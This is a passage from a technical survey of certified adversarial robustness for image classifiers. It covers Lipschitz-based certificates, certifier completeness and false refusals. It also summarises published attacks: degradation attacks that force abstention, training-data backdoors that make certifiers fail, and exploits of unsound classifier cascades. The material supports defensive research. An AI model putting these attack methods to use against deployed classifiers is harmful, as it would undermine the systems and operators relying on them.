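y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (yᵢ + Kᵢⱼε),

where yᵢ is the score of class i and Kᵢⱼ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the difference between scores j and i. Each term is a rival's score plus the most it could gain on class j within the ball. If j still has the highest score, the input is certified.

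In the small network with K = 1 and ε = 0.5, the scores of A, B and ⊥ at input 0 are 1, 0 and 0.5, so the output is A. At input 1.8 they are 2.8, 2.6 and 3.1, so the output is ⊥. The network now refuses inputs in a band around each decision boundary.

A simpler version of the formula replaces Kᵢⱼ with Kᵢ + Kⱼ, the sum of the two scores' Lipschitz constants. In the small network these constants are 1 and 2, and the radius at input 0 drops from 1 to 1/3. The radius is smaller because the sum allows for A's score falling while B's rises, which never happens in this network.

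No training image has ⊥ as its correct label, so ordinary training penalises the network whenever it fails to certify an image. It can reduce the penalty by widening its margins or by lowering K. Leino and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 63% on MNIST at an l2 budget of 1.58, several points above earlier methods. (Other researchers later found a coding error in the reference certifier, which a later section covers.)

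Leino and colleagues also prove that, for any finite set of inputs that a local constant can certify, there is another function that gives those inputs the same labels and that a global constant can certify. Certified inputs with different labels must lie more than 2ε apart, which makes it possible to build a function whose margin grows steadily with distance from the boundary. For the small network, the margin 2 − x is such a function. It gives the same label as the original at every x and has a constant of 1. Its certificate is exact everywhere, with a radius of 2 at input 0 and 5 at input −3. The proof does not show that training will find such a function for real images.

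### Layers that preserve length

Another approach is to make every layer 1-Lipschitz, so that the product is 1. Rescaling an existing network to meet this constraint does not increase the radius. Dividing the small network's layers by √5 and √2, for example, lowers the bound on K to 1 but shrinks the margin at input 0 by the same factor, to 0.32. The network has to be trained to have large margins under the constraint, which is harder when layers shrink distances. Most designs therefore favour orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length.

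Brau and colleagues sort these designs by how they impose the constraint. One of the oldest adds the penalty ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training objective, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero only when W is orthogonal, but in practice training only brings W close to orthogonal, so K is not strictly 1. Most later designs compute W from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always gives a suitable matrix. BRONet (2025) uses I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which is a reflection for any V with VᵀV invertible.

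*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) starts with orthogonal matrices and rotates each one slightly at every training step. Because the rotations are small, a few matrix multiplications approximate them well. Once per pass through the data, the method resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one. This reduced the computation enough to train a model with two billion parameters.

The activation function also affects how tight the bound is. The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but a ReLU network that computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has two layers of norm √2, so the product of the norms gives a bound of 2. A network with MinMax, an activation that sorts pairs of numbers, can compute |x| with no layer norm above 1. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, MinMax sorts this into (−|x|, |x|)/√2, and the second layer subtracts the first number from the second and divides by √2 to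 get |x|.

*1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (Prach and Lampert, 2023) proves that networks of 1-Lipschitz layers with MinMax cannot represent a zigzag function of one input that rises with slope 1 up to −½, falls until ½ and then rises again. The paper proposes an activation with three straight pieces, which lets such networks represent every 1-Lipschitz function of one input made of finitely many straight pieces. Another remedy is to use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with plain ReLUs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Whether this extends to several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs, remains open.

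### Convex networks for one sensitive class

Some tasks need protection in only one direction. For example, a spammer wants a filter to label spam as harmless and has no reason to attempt the reverse. For such tasks, *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) introduces a network whose certificate uses the slope at the input, not the steepest slope anywhere.

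The network computes g(φ(x)) and reports the sensitive class, here spam, if the result is positive. The feature map φ is a simple function with a known Lipschitz constant Lip(φ), and g is convex, so its graph never dips below any of its tangent planes. An input in the sensitive class is robust within the radius

r(x) = g(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ) · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖*),

where ∇g is the gradient and ‖·‖* is the dual norm (l2 for an l2 budget, l1 for an l-infinity one). The tangent plane at φ(x) cannot reach zero within a distance of g/‖∇g‖*, and g lies on or above the plane, so g cannot either. Dividing by Lip(φ) converts the distance between features into a distance between inputs.

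Suppose g(x) = max(2 − x, −10 − 10x) and φ(x) = x. The label again switches at x = 2, but g has slope −10 to the left of −4/3, so its global Lipschitz constant is 10. At input 0, where g is 2, the global constant certifies a radius of 0.2. The slope there is only −1, so the convex certificate gives the exact radius of 2. A convex function cannot get steeper as it decreases, so the slope at the input limits how fast g can fall from there. The small network's margin rises and then falls, so it is not convex and this certificate does not apply to it.

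Pfrommer and colleagues keep g convex by using ReLUs and forbidding negative weights on connections between hidden layers. Without a feature map, the inputs outside the sensitive class would have to form a convex region, so their map φ replaces each input value with two values, its difference from the dataset's mean and the absolute value of that difference. Lip(φ) is then at most √2 in the l2 norm. The certificate takes one gradient computation and works for every lp norm. It covers only inputs in the sensitive class. An operator can enlarge the radii by moving the threshold, but the classifier then labels more legitimate messages as spam.

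### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the two leading approaches for l2 budgets. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, so its guarantee is only probabilistic. BRONet and LipNeXt have the highest recent figures on CIFAR-10 among methods with an absolute guarantee. Hu and colleagues report results with and without extra training images from a generative model.

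| CIFAR-10 | Generated images | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet (2025) | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

These budgets are small. An l2 budget of 36/255 lets an attacker change one colour value of one pixel by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step each. Among networks trained without generated images, a 2022 network called AOL still has a higher certified accuracy at 108/255 (49.0%), but it labels only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly.

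ImageNet, with photographs in 1,000 classes, is much harder.

| ImageNet | Generated images | Budget | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | no | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | no | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two LipNeXt rows are for separate networks, each trained for its own budget. At ε = 1, the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison certified 14.2%. At ε = 36/255, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points if neither uses generated images, but by only half a point if BRONet does. LipNeXt also has more than twenty times as many parameters as BRONet.

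On CIFAR-10, the best LipNeXt network labels 11% of the test images correctly but does not certify them at 36/255. Some of these refusals may be false, and an exact K might not eliminate all the false ones.

### Straight frontiers and curved distances

ReLU and MinMax networks are piecewise linear, so their decision boundaries consist of flat pieces. Leino (2023) observes in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that the points at a fixed Euclidean distance from such a boundary still generally form a surface with curved parts. To identify the robust inputs exactly, a certifier would have to follow those curves.

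Leino's definition of completeness lets the learner choose how to implement the classifier. Let 𝓕 be a hypothesis class, meaning a family of functions such as all those that ReLU networks can compute. A certifier is complete on 𝓕 if, for every classifier F that some function in 𝓕 produces, there is a function f′ in 𝓕 such that

- f′ gives the same label as F at every point, and
- the inputs the certifier certifies for f′ are exactly the locally robust inputs of F.

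Ordinary completeness requires the second condition to hold for every function in the class. No polynomial-time certifier can meet this requirement for ReLU networks unless P = NP. Leino's version requires the condition to hold for only one well-chosen function for each decision boundary.

Under this definition, Leino proves that Lipschitz certification is complete on the class of all functions with a finite Lipschitz constant. The proof gives the predicted class a score equal to the input's distance from the decision boundary and every other class a score of zero. If two inputs have the same label, the triangle inequality bounds the difference between their margins by the distance between them. If their labels differ, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances from the boundary add up to no more than the distance between them. K is therefore 1, and the certified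 radius equals the true one. For the small network, this construction again gives the margin 2 − x.

Leino's other theorem is a negative result about the certified frontier, which is the set of points that a certifier only just certifies. Leino proves that if a certifier's frontier is always piecewise linear on piecewise-linear networks, the certifier is incomplete on the class of such networks. The theorem applies to Lipschitz certification because its frontier is the set of points where m = Kε, which is piecewise linear if m is.

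The counterexample has two inputs and the boundary max(x₁, x₂) = 0, which forms a right-angled corner at the origin. Where both inputs are positive, the points at distance ε from the boundary form a quarter circle, √(x₁² + x₂²) = ε. No finite number of straight pieces can match this curve. The small network doesn't have this problem because it has only one input, so its boundary has no such corners.

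The simplest network with this boundary has margin max(x₁, x₂), whose true Lipschitz constant is 1. At the input (0.4, 0.4) the margin is 0.4, so the certifier refuses the input at ε = 0.5. The input is in fact robust at that radius, because the nearest boundary point, the corner, is 0.57 away.

The gap grows when more faces meet. If d perpendicular faces form the corner, the point (ε, ..., ε) has a margin of only ε but lies √d·ε from the boundary. With 100 faces, the certifier can certify only one tenth of the true distance. The certifier refuses every input inside the cube of side ε that has this point and the corner as opposite vertices, but only the inputs within ε of the corner are not robust. Those inputs make up 79% of the cube for two faces, 52% for three and 0.25% for ten, so with ten faces nearly all the refused inputs in the cube are robust. How much this matters in practice depends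 on how many faces meet near real images, which the thought experiment does not address.

Leino proves that certification with local Lipschitz constants is also incomplete on piecewise-linear networks, even if the certifier knows the constants exactly. Such a network has only finitely many slopes, so the local constant can only change in jumps as the ball moves, while the margin changes continuously. Next to a jump, the certifier must refuse some point whose distance from the boundary is exactly ε.

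Fast-Lin, one of the linear-bound methods described earlier, seems unlikely to have a piecewise-linear frontier, although Leino suggests that it, too, has one. The slopes of its bounding lines depend on the position of the ball, and in the small network its bound near input 0 contains the term x²/(2ε), so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

### How much capacity a corner needs

A piecewise-linear network can approximate a curve with many short pieces, so extra neurons can reduce the false refusals. To test how many are needed, Leino generated two-dimensional data along the right-angled corner, with every point at least ε from it, and trained GloRo networks with MinMax activations. Two hidden neurons are enough to represent the boundary, but a network with 20 still failed to certify many points, and only the network with 200 came close to certifying everything. The smaller networks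 learned a less sharp corner to compensate, so the limitation may show up partly as lower accuracy instead of false refusals.

The hundredfold overhead probably owes more to training than to geometry. The margin

max(x₁, x₂, (x₁ + x₂)/√2)

has the same boundary and a true constant of 1, but adds one straight piece across the corner. The farthest refused point is now 1.08ε from the boundary instead of 1.41ε. Applying the same function to pairs of inputs, then to pairs of results, deals with larger corners. For 1,024 perpendicular faces it takes ten rounds and 1,023 copies of the function, and the farthest refused point is at most 2.2ε from the boundary instead of 32ε.

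This works only if the certifier uses the true Lipschitz constant. In the most direct implementation of the three-way maximum, the first layer has norm √2, so a certifier that multiplied layer norms would use K = √2 and certify fewer points than it did without the extra piece. The network has to be large enough to round off its corners and built so that the product of its layer norms stays a tight bound on the true constant.

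Leino also argues that training rewards a network for rounding off only the corners near training images. A robust test image near a different corner may still not be certified.

### Smooth activations

Leino proposes smooth activation functions as an alternative to ever larger networks. Like MinMax, they would have to preserve the length of gradients, but they would also let the network's margin follow curves. As evidence, he cites randomized smoothing, which has a curved frontier and certifies more inputs than deterministic methods. Brau and colleagues show that smoothing is also a Lipschitz certificate, because averaging over noise of standard deviation σ yields a function that, after a standard rescaling, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. But smoothing differs from deterministic methods in other ways too, so its success does not show that curvature is the cause.

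Certified accuracy has risen since 2023 without smooth activations. Leino put the best deterministic result on CIFAR-10 at about 60%, while LipNeXt reaches 73.2%, or 81.7% with generated images. LipNeXt's piecewise linear activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Hu and colleagues compared four piecewise linear activations, whose certified accuracies at 36/255 differed by only 0.7 points. *LipSSD* (2026), which applies the same principles to object detection, uses GroupSort, the general form of MinMax. None of these papers tests a smooth activation, so the proposal remains open.

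LipNeXt's scaling experiments also give little sign that larger networks gain mainly from rounding off corners. On 400 ImageNet classes at ε = 1, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% and ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. The certified share of correctly labelled images rose only from 57% to 58%. It should have risen more if the extra capacity had mainly removed false refusals. This evidence is weak, though, because the wider network also labels harder images correctly, and these may lie closer to the boundary.

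LipNeXt does contain one curved operation. Before the final scores, it pools each channel over the image by taking the square root of the sum of squares. This is the formula for distance from a corner. With such a pooling step, a network can compute the margin

√(ReLU(x₁)² + ReLU(x₂)²) + min(0, max(x₁, x₂)),

which equals the exact distance from Leino's corner on one side and minus that distance on the other. Its true constant is 1, so a certifier that knows this makes no false refusals at any budget. Leino's negative theorem therefore does not apply to LipNeXt, even though its activations are piecewise linear. Hu and colleagues varied the activation but not the pooling, so their results do not show whether the curvature raises certified accuracy.

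## Why inputs near the decision boundary are refused

Inputs within ε of the decision boundary are not robust, so a sound certifier must refuse them. If the certifier is also incomplete, it refuses some robust inputs too, usually in a band just beyond that distance, and certifies inputs farther away.

### The three bands in the small network

The small network's boundary is at x = 2. At ε = 1.75 the line divides as follows.

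| Inputs | Label | Locally robust | Triangle relaxation | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.75 | A | yes | certifies | certify |
| −0.75 to −0.46 | A | yes | certifies | refuse |
| −0.46 to 0.25 | A | yes | refuses | refuse |
| 0.25 to 3.75 | A, then B | no | refuses | refuse |
| 3.75 to 7.25 | B | yes | certifies | refuse |
| Above 7.25 | B | yes | certifies | certify |

The thresholds on the left come from the bounds derived earlier, with the ball centred on an input c instead of 0. Interval bounds allow h1 = 0 together with h2 = 2(c + 1.75) − 1, so the resulting bound on the margin is −1.5 − 2c, which is positive only when c is below −0.75. The triangle relaxation's bound is 1 − (2c + 2.5)(1.75 − c)/3.5, which reaches zero at c = (1 − √8)/4, or about −0.46.

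On the right, the triangle relaxation makes no false refusals because both hidden units stay on throughout the ball around every robust input, which leaves nothing to relax. Interval bounds still treat the two units as independent, so they refuse inputs up to 5.25 from the boundary, three times the budget.

The slack is the true smallest margin in the ball minus the certifier's lower bound on it. A certifier falsely refuses an input when the true smallest margin is positive but no larger than the slack. The width of the false-refusal band therefore depends on the certifier and on the location in input space. For robust inputs close to non-robust ones, the smallest margin is barely above zero, so even a small slack causes a refusal, and false refusals tend to gather there.

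Inputs near the boundary only tend to be refused, because the slack also varies. At ε = 1.49, the triangle relaxation certifies the input 0.5, which is 1.5 from the boundary, but refuses 0.25, which is 1.75 away. Both results depend on the impossible combination of h1 = 0 with a positive h2, where the margin is 1 − h2. In that combination, the relaxation lets h2 reach 1.03 around 0.25, which makes the margin negative, but only 0.99 around 0.5, which keeps it positive. With more than one input dimension, the band also widens where flat pieces of the boundary meet, as in Leino's corner example.

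The bands matter more when more real inputs fall in them, and certified accuracy at several budgets gives a rough idea of how many do. For the LipNeXt network trained with generated images, each increase of 36/255 in the budget, starting from zero, lowers certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11 to 13 points, so there is no wide gap between the boundary and the images. Certified distances are underestimates, though, so some of the images must be farther away than these figures suggest.

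On the boundary itself, where scores tie, an arbitrarily small change can alter the label, so a certificate would be false at any budget. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler et al., 2025) reports that the reference certifier for GloRo networks nevertheless certified any output whose scores were all equal, at every budget. The paper confirms this on models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST. The fault was in the code, since the GloRo formula does not certify ties.

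### What a certificate proves about an altered input

A running system receives only the input x′, which someone may have altered from a valid input x. A valid input is one the task itself produces, such as a picture taken by a camera. Even when the system never receives x, a certificate at x′ can still protect the user, by the following argument.

1. The network labels the valid input x correctly.
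2. The attacker moved x by at most ε to get x′.
3. A sound certifier issued a certificate at x′, so every point within ε of x′ has the label F(x′).
4. Distance is the same in both directions, so x is one of those points and F(x) = F(x′).
5. F(x) is the correct label, so F(x′) is too.

Mangal and colleagues contrast this protection with defences that test robustness by attacking the input or try to clean it before classifying it, neither of which can guarantee step 4.

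The certifier checks only the third step. The first step depends on the network's accuracy, which an operator knows only as an average. This step fails on 7.3% of test images for the LipNeXt network above, and the certifier can then certify a wrong answer. The second step is an assumption about the attacker. The valid input doesn't need a certificate. At ε = 0.75, a certifier must refuse the valid input 1.5, which is 0.5 from the boundary. If an attacker moves it to 1, farther from the boundary, the certifier can certify the result, and A is still the right answer.

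A sound certifier therefore also refuses every input x′ that an attack within the budget produces by changing x enough to change its label. The ball around x′ contains x, and F(x) differs from F(x′), so x′ is not locally robust.

A refusal does not show that an input was attacked. The certifier refuses the input 1.5 even if nobody has altered it. In practice, such refusals can far outnumber those caused by attacks. At 36/255, LipNeXt refuses at least 11% of unaltered test images, counting only those it labels correctly. Suppose one input in 1,000 comes from an attacker and the certifier refuses all of those. Out of 1,000 inputs, it would then refuse about one from an attacker and at least 110 ordinary images, so fewer than 1% of refusals would be due to attacks.

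This makes it hard to accept Cullen and colleagues' claim that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable and actionable information that certification currently provides. They are right that a successful attack within the budget always produces an input without a certificate, but at these rates almost every refusal would be a false alarm. An operator would probably learn more from a sudden rise in refusals than from any single refusal.

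### Harmless inputs that even a complete certifier refuses

A complete certifier makes no false refusals, but it still refuses some inputs that the network could safely have answered. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls this over-caution and argues that it is inherent in any defence that checks local robustness. A refusal is over-cautious when the input is not locally robust but has the same label as every valid input within ε of it.

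Suppose ε is 0.75 and the small network has only two valid inputs, 1 with label A and 3 with label B. An attacker can move the first anywhere between 0.25 and 1.75. The network outputs A throughout that range, so no attack can change the label. But the ball around 1.75 extends to 2.5, where the network outputs B. A complete certifier correctly finds that 1.75 is not locally robust and refuses it. The only valid input within 0.75 of 1.75 is 1, so A would have been the right answer.

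Tighter bounds cannot remove this refusal, because it is correct by the definition of local robustness. The definition treats every point in the ball as a possible original input. If 2.4 were also a valid input, with label B, an attacker could have moved it to 1.75, and the answer A would be wrong. To determine whether this could happen, the certifier would need a description of all valid inputs, which nobody can write for photographs.

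An attacker who cannot change any label can still exploit the system's over-caution to make it refuse inputs that it would otherwise answer correctly. Leino and colleagues call this a degradation attack and report that it worked against what were then the leading certified defences.

To rule out a forced refusal at x, the certifier has to certify every point that the attacker can reach. With a complete certifier, this means that the ε-ball around each of those points must have a single label. Together these balls fill the ball of radius 2ε around x, because any point within 2ε of x has a midpoint with x that is within ε of both. Guaranteed service therefore requires local robustness at 2ε, twice the budget that protects the label. At ε = 0.75 the small network gives:

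| Certifier | Certifies unaltered inputs | Certifies them after any change up to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | below 1.25 and above 2.75 | below 0.5 and above 3.5 |
| Intervals | below 0.25 and above 4.25 | below −0.5 and above 5 |

The complete certifier accepts both valid inputs, 1 and 3, when they are unaltered, but an attacker can force it to refuse either. False refusals make this attack easier, because the attacker only has to push an input into the band of false refusals. A certifier that uses intervals refuses both inputs even without an attack.

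For at least some certifiers, an operator can measure guaranteed service offline by running the certifier on the test set at 2ε. If intervals certify x at 2ε, they also certify every x′ within ε of x at budget ε, because the ε-ball around x′ lies inside the 2ε-ball around x, and intervals over a smaller region are never wider. The same holds for a global Lipschitz certificate. It certifies x at 2ε only if the margin exceeds 2Kε, and moving to x′ lowers the margin by at most Kε, which leaves more than the Kε needed. LipNeXt uses certificates of this type. Against an attacker with a budget of 36/255, the network is guaranteed to keep the right label on 81.7% of test images. It is guaranteed to keep answering on 68.6%, the share it certifies at 72/255. The attacker may be able to force a refusal on the difference, 13.1% of test images.

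Guaranteed service also requires valid inputs with different labels to lie more than 4ε apart, rather than the 2ε that robustness requires, because the balls around them have twice the radius. The valid inputs 1 and 3 are 2 apart. At ε = 0.75, that is enough for robustness, which requires more than 1.5, but not for guaranteed service, which requires more than 3. No network could guarantee service at both inputs, however well it was trained and however exact the certifier.

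### Networks with an abstain class

The GloRo networks described earlier build refusal into the network as an extra class, ⊥. Cullen and colleagues describe the property that such networks aim for as global robustness, meaning that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same output or at least one of them gets ⊥. The regions where the network outputs A and B must therefore be separated by a gap of at least ε, in which the output is ⊥.

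GloRo's rule leaves a wider gap than this definition requires. In the small network, with K = 1 and ε = 0.75, it refuses inputs between 1.25 and 2.75, a gap of 2ε, or 1.5. At half the budget, the same rule would refuse only inputs between 1.625 and 2.375, a gap of 0.75. Guaranteed service would then extend to every input below 0.875, instead of only those below 0.5.

The narrower gap protects fewer valid inputs. For example, the system with the narrow gap refuses the valid input 1.9, whose label is A. If an attacker moves this input by 0.6, to 2.5, that system answers B, while the system with the wide gap returns ⊥. The protection argument holds for every valid input that the network labels correctly if the gap is wide, but only for valid inputs that the system would have answered unaltered if the gap is narrow. An operator who accepts the refusal of 1.9 may still mind that an attacker can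 turn it into a wrong answer.

*Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) reduces refusals by certifying a weaker guarantee than a single fixed label. Vision researchers often use top-k accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the k highest-scoring classes. The paper defines a corresponding form of robustness, called relaxed top-K. Suppose an image has scores of 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0 for three classes, and no attack within ε can change the difference between two scores by more than 1. An attack could swap the first two classes, so a check on the single label must refuse. But the third class cannot enter the top two, so a certifier can still guarantee that the top two classes remain the same pair. This guarantee is useful if the two classes are breeds of dog, but much less so if they are a stop sign and a speed limit sign.

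### Fallbacks, and attackers who trigger them

When the system abstains, the user gets no answer unless a fallback provides one. Mangal and colleagues mention rejecting the input or flagging it for a person. Lorenz and colleagues point out that most work on certifiers omits this step, although European guidelines and legislation on trustworthy AI already include the combination of model, checker and fallback. In their analysis, any fallback with limited time or money reduces either the system's integrity (how far users can rely on its answers) or its availability. A mail server can set a doubtful message aside for review, but an obstacle detector in a moving car has no time for that, and a simpler backup detector would probably make more mistakes.

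An attacker can therefore do harm by deliberately causing refusals. Lorenz and colleagues show how to prepare this attack by planting a backdoor during training. In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker influences training so that the network misclassifies inputs containing a particular trigger, such as a sticker on a traffic sign. The network behaves normally without the trigger, so testing on clean data doesn't reveal the backdoor. In Lorenz and colleagues' version, the trigger instead makes the certifier fail to prove robustness, so the system abstains whether or not the network's prediction is right.

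The paper considers two kinds of attacker. One supplies the trained model, which is realistic because many companies buy models from outside. The other can only add a few samples to the training data, for example when developers collect that data from users or the web. In both cases, poisoning 1% of the data was enough for the attack to work, and certified robustness fell by up to 95 percentage points. The attack worked on several datasets, network architectures and certifiers, mainly certifiers that use linear bounds, such as CROWN and DeepPoly. Defences adapted from work on ordinary backdoors had little or no effect.

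The certifier stays sound, so every certificate it issues is still true, but the attack can overload the fallback. Suppose a system normally certifies 97 of every 100 inputs. If every input carried the trigger and the certification rate fell by the full 95 percentage points, the fallback would have to handle 98 inputs instead of 3, about 33 times as many. An attacker who controlled only a tenth of the traffic would raise the number to about 12.5, roughly four times the usual load. A human review team sized for 3% of inputs would struggle to keep up in either case.

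Robustness at 2ε does not prevent a sticker attack, because a sticker can change the pixels it covers by far more than ε.

### Handing refused inputs to a second network

When a network's certifier refuses an input, a system can try a second certified network, then perhaps a third, and return the first certified label it gets. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a cascade can be unsound even if every certifier in it is sound. The cascades described earlier, which run different certifiers on one network, stay sound.

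We can show this with just the small network and a second network that answers A below x = 1 and B above it. Both have complete certifiers at ε = 0.5.

| Input | Small network | Second network | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | A, certified | B, refused | A, certified |
| 1.6 | A, refused | B, certified | B, certified |

The two inputs are only 0.2 apart, but the cascade gives them different labels and certifies both. Each certificate is correct for its own network. The certificate at 1.4 proves that the small network outputs A everywhere between 0.9 and 1.9, but not that the network's certifier accepts every point in that range. Where the certifier refuses, the cascade switches to the second network. The cascade's label would be constant across the ball around an input if the small network were certified at every point in the ball, which is the 2ε condition again.

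Mangal and colleagues wrote an attack that exploits this switch and tested it on cascades that other researchers had trained for MNIST and CIFAR-10. It found adversarial examples for up to 88% of the images that a cascade labelled correctly and reported as certified. One cascade had a reported certified accuracy of 97% but an accuracy of 11% under attack. Published certified accuracies for such cascades are therefore invalid. The cascades' accuracy under attack was also almost always lower than the certified accuracy of their best single network, so adding networks generally made the systems less robust.

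If the system gives no answer when no network certifies, the damage is limited. Suppose an attacker moves a valid input x by at most ε, to x′, and one of the networks certifies x′. That network gives x the same label as x′, so the answer can be wrong only if that network also mislabels x. The inputs at risk are therefore those that at least one network in the cascade mislabels. In the example, if the true label of 1.4 is A, the second network mislabels it. A cascade gains certified accuracy from networks that succeed on different inputs, so a cascade that appears to gain a lot may also have many inputs at risk. When no network certifies, the cascades in the paper instead return the last network's label without a certificate, and a system that uses this label has no protection.

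Mangal and colleagues propose weighted voting as a sound alternative. Each network votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. The ensemble issues a certificate only if the winner's certified votes outnumber the certified votes for any rival plus all the uncertified votes. Certified votes cannot change within the ball, so the winner would still win even if every uncertified vote went to its strongest rival. With the two networks above, at equal weights, voting refuses both 1.4 and 1.6, because each input gets one certified vote and one uncertified vote, and the certified vote does not outnumber the other.

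Three networks with equal votes can certify more samples together than any of them does alone, but two cannot. In a thought experiment in the same paper, each of three networks has a certified accuracy of 50% on 100 samples, and exactly two of them certify the right label on each of the first 75. The ensemble's certified accuracy is then 75%. If all three succeeded on the same 50 samples, it would be only 50%. The gain requires networks that succeed on different samples but still overlap in pairs, and the paper leaves open how to train them.

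*Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) combines an accurate network and a robust one by mixing their outputs at every input instead of switching between them. The paper proves that if the robust network has a certificate, no attack within a radius given by a formula can make the mixture misclassify the input. To see why such a guarantee is possible, suppose that both networks output probabilities and the robust one has weight α and margin m. Whatever an attacker does to the accurate network, the mixture's margin is at least αm − (1 − α). The label is therefore safe wherever m stays above (1 − α)/α, which is 0.25 for α = 0.8. The accurate network still determines the label where the robust network's margin is small, and many of those inputs lie close to the robust network's boundary.

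### Certified inputs with wrong labels

The protection argument assumes that the attacker stays within ε. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) dropped that assumption in *Breaking certified defenses* and searched for images that look natural to a person but that the network mislabels and the certifier certifies. The changes they make to an image are smooth and roughly preserve its colour balance, so they can be large in the l2 or l-infinity norm without being conspicuous. In one example, a network labels an altered photograph of a black swan as a hook, with a large certified radius.

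The bands explain why such an attack needs a large change. To turn a correctly labelled input into one certified with another label, the attacker has to move it across the boundary and at least ε beyond. In the small network at ε = 0.75, the input 1 has to move by more than 1.75 before a complete certifier certifies it as B. Intervals have a wide band of false refusals, so with them the input has to move by more than 3.25. False refusals therefore make this attack a little harder, but they leave many robust inputs uncertified.

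Ghiasi and colleagues mostly tested randomized smoothing, which certifies each image within a radius that depends on the amount of added noise, σ. The less restricted of their two attacks succeeded on every test image for which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, and the other on 98.5%. They then compared the average certified radius of the attack images with that of unaltered images.

| Dataset | σ | Unaltered images | Attack images |
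|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that attack images have larger radii, which is true on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. To save computation, they tried only ten target classes per image on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii there too. Either way, the table is evidence against using the size of the radius to detect attacks. Cullen and colleagues suggest that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii because they lie near a boundary, but call this a heuristic without theoretical support. On CIFAR-10, this heuristic would have ranked the attack images as safer than the unattacked ones.

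Ghiasi and colleagues warn against treating a certificate as a sign that the label is correct. They do not claim to have refuted any certificate, because the label is constant within the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues go further and question whether a partial guarantee is better than none. They argue that the word "guarantee" may lead operators to neglect other security measures, so that certification produces only the appearance of security. They offer no evidence that this has happened, and there may be none, because certified systems are still rare outside research.

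In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal and colleagues defend certification within a norm as a minimum requirement, because a network that fails under tiny pixel changes is unlikely to be safe against an attacker with more freedom. They also argue that nobody can formally specify when two images mean the same thing to a person. A system could use a second network to judge similarity, but an attacker could then fool both networks at once, and a certificate that depended on the second would be unsound. Some larger changes can be described precisely. A rotation, for example, is described by a single angle, and a certifier can bound the effect of all angles up to a limit much as it bounds pixel changes. But the smooth changes that Ghiasi and colleagues used have no such short description, so this approach does not address their attack.

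A certificate may be some evidence that the label is right if nobody has attacked the input. Mangal and colleagues cite work on vision-based control systems in which networks trained for robustness were more often correct where they were locally robust. This is a correlation, so an attacker who can change an input by more than ε can pick a result where the network is locally robust but wrong.

Certificates can also directly help an attacker, who can skip the region within a certified radius because it contains no adversarial examples. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A system that abstains cannot follow this advice completely, because users generally notice when it declines to answer or passes their input to a slower fallback. Anyone who can submit inputs can therefore find out roughly where the refusals begin.

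## Why many certifiers need ReLU or layered feedforward networks

Many certifiers require ReLU activations, a plain stack of layers, or both. Li and colleagues list every complete verifier in their survey under feedforward ReLU networks. They add that typical linear relaxations mainly support the same networks, although extensions exist. Some of these restrictions follow from the mathematics of the network's operations, while others exist only because nobody has implemented the missing operation.

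### What ReLU makes exact

A ReLU has two linear pieces, so checking a finite number of on/off cases can answer any question about the network. The mixed-integer encoding is exact for the same reason, and the sides of the triangle relaxation follow directly from the bounds l and u.

Every activation made of finitely many straight pieces has these advantages. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, also has two pieces. Max pooling, which many image networks use to shrink a picture, keeps only the largest value in each patch. ReLUs can compute this maximum exactly, as in the earlier example with two inputs, so a tool that accepts ReLU but rejects max pooling is limited by its software.

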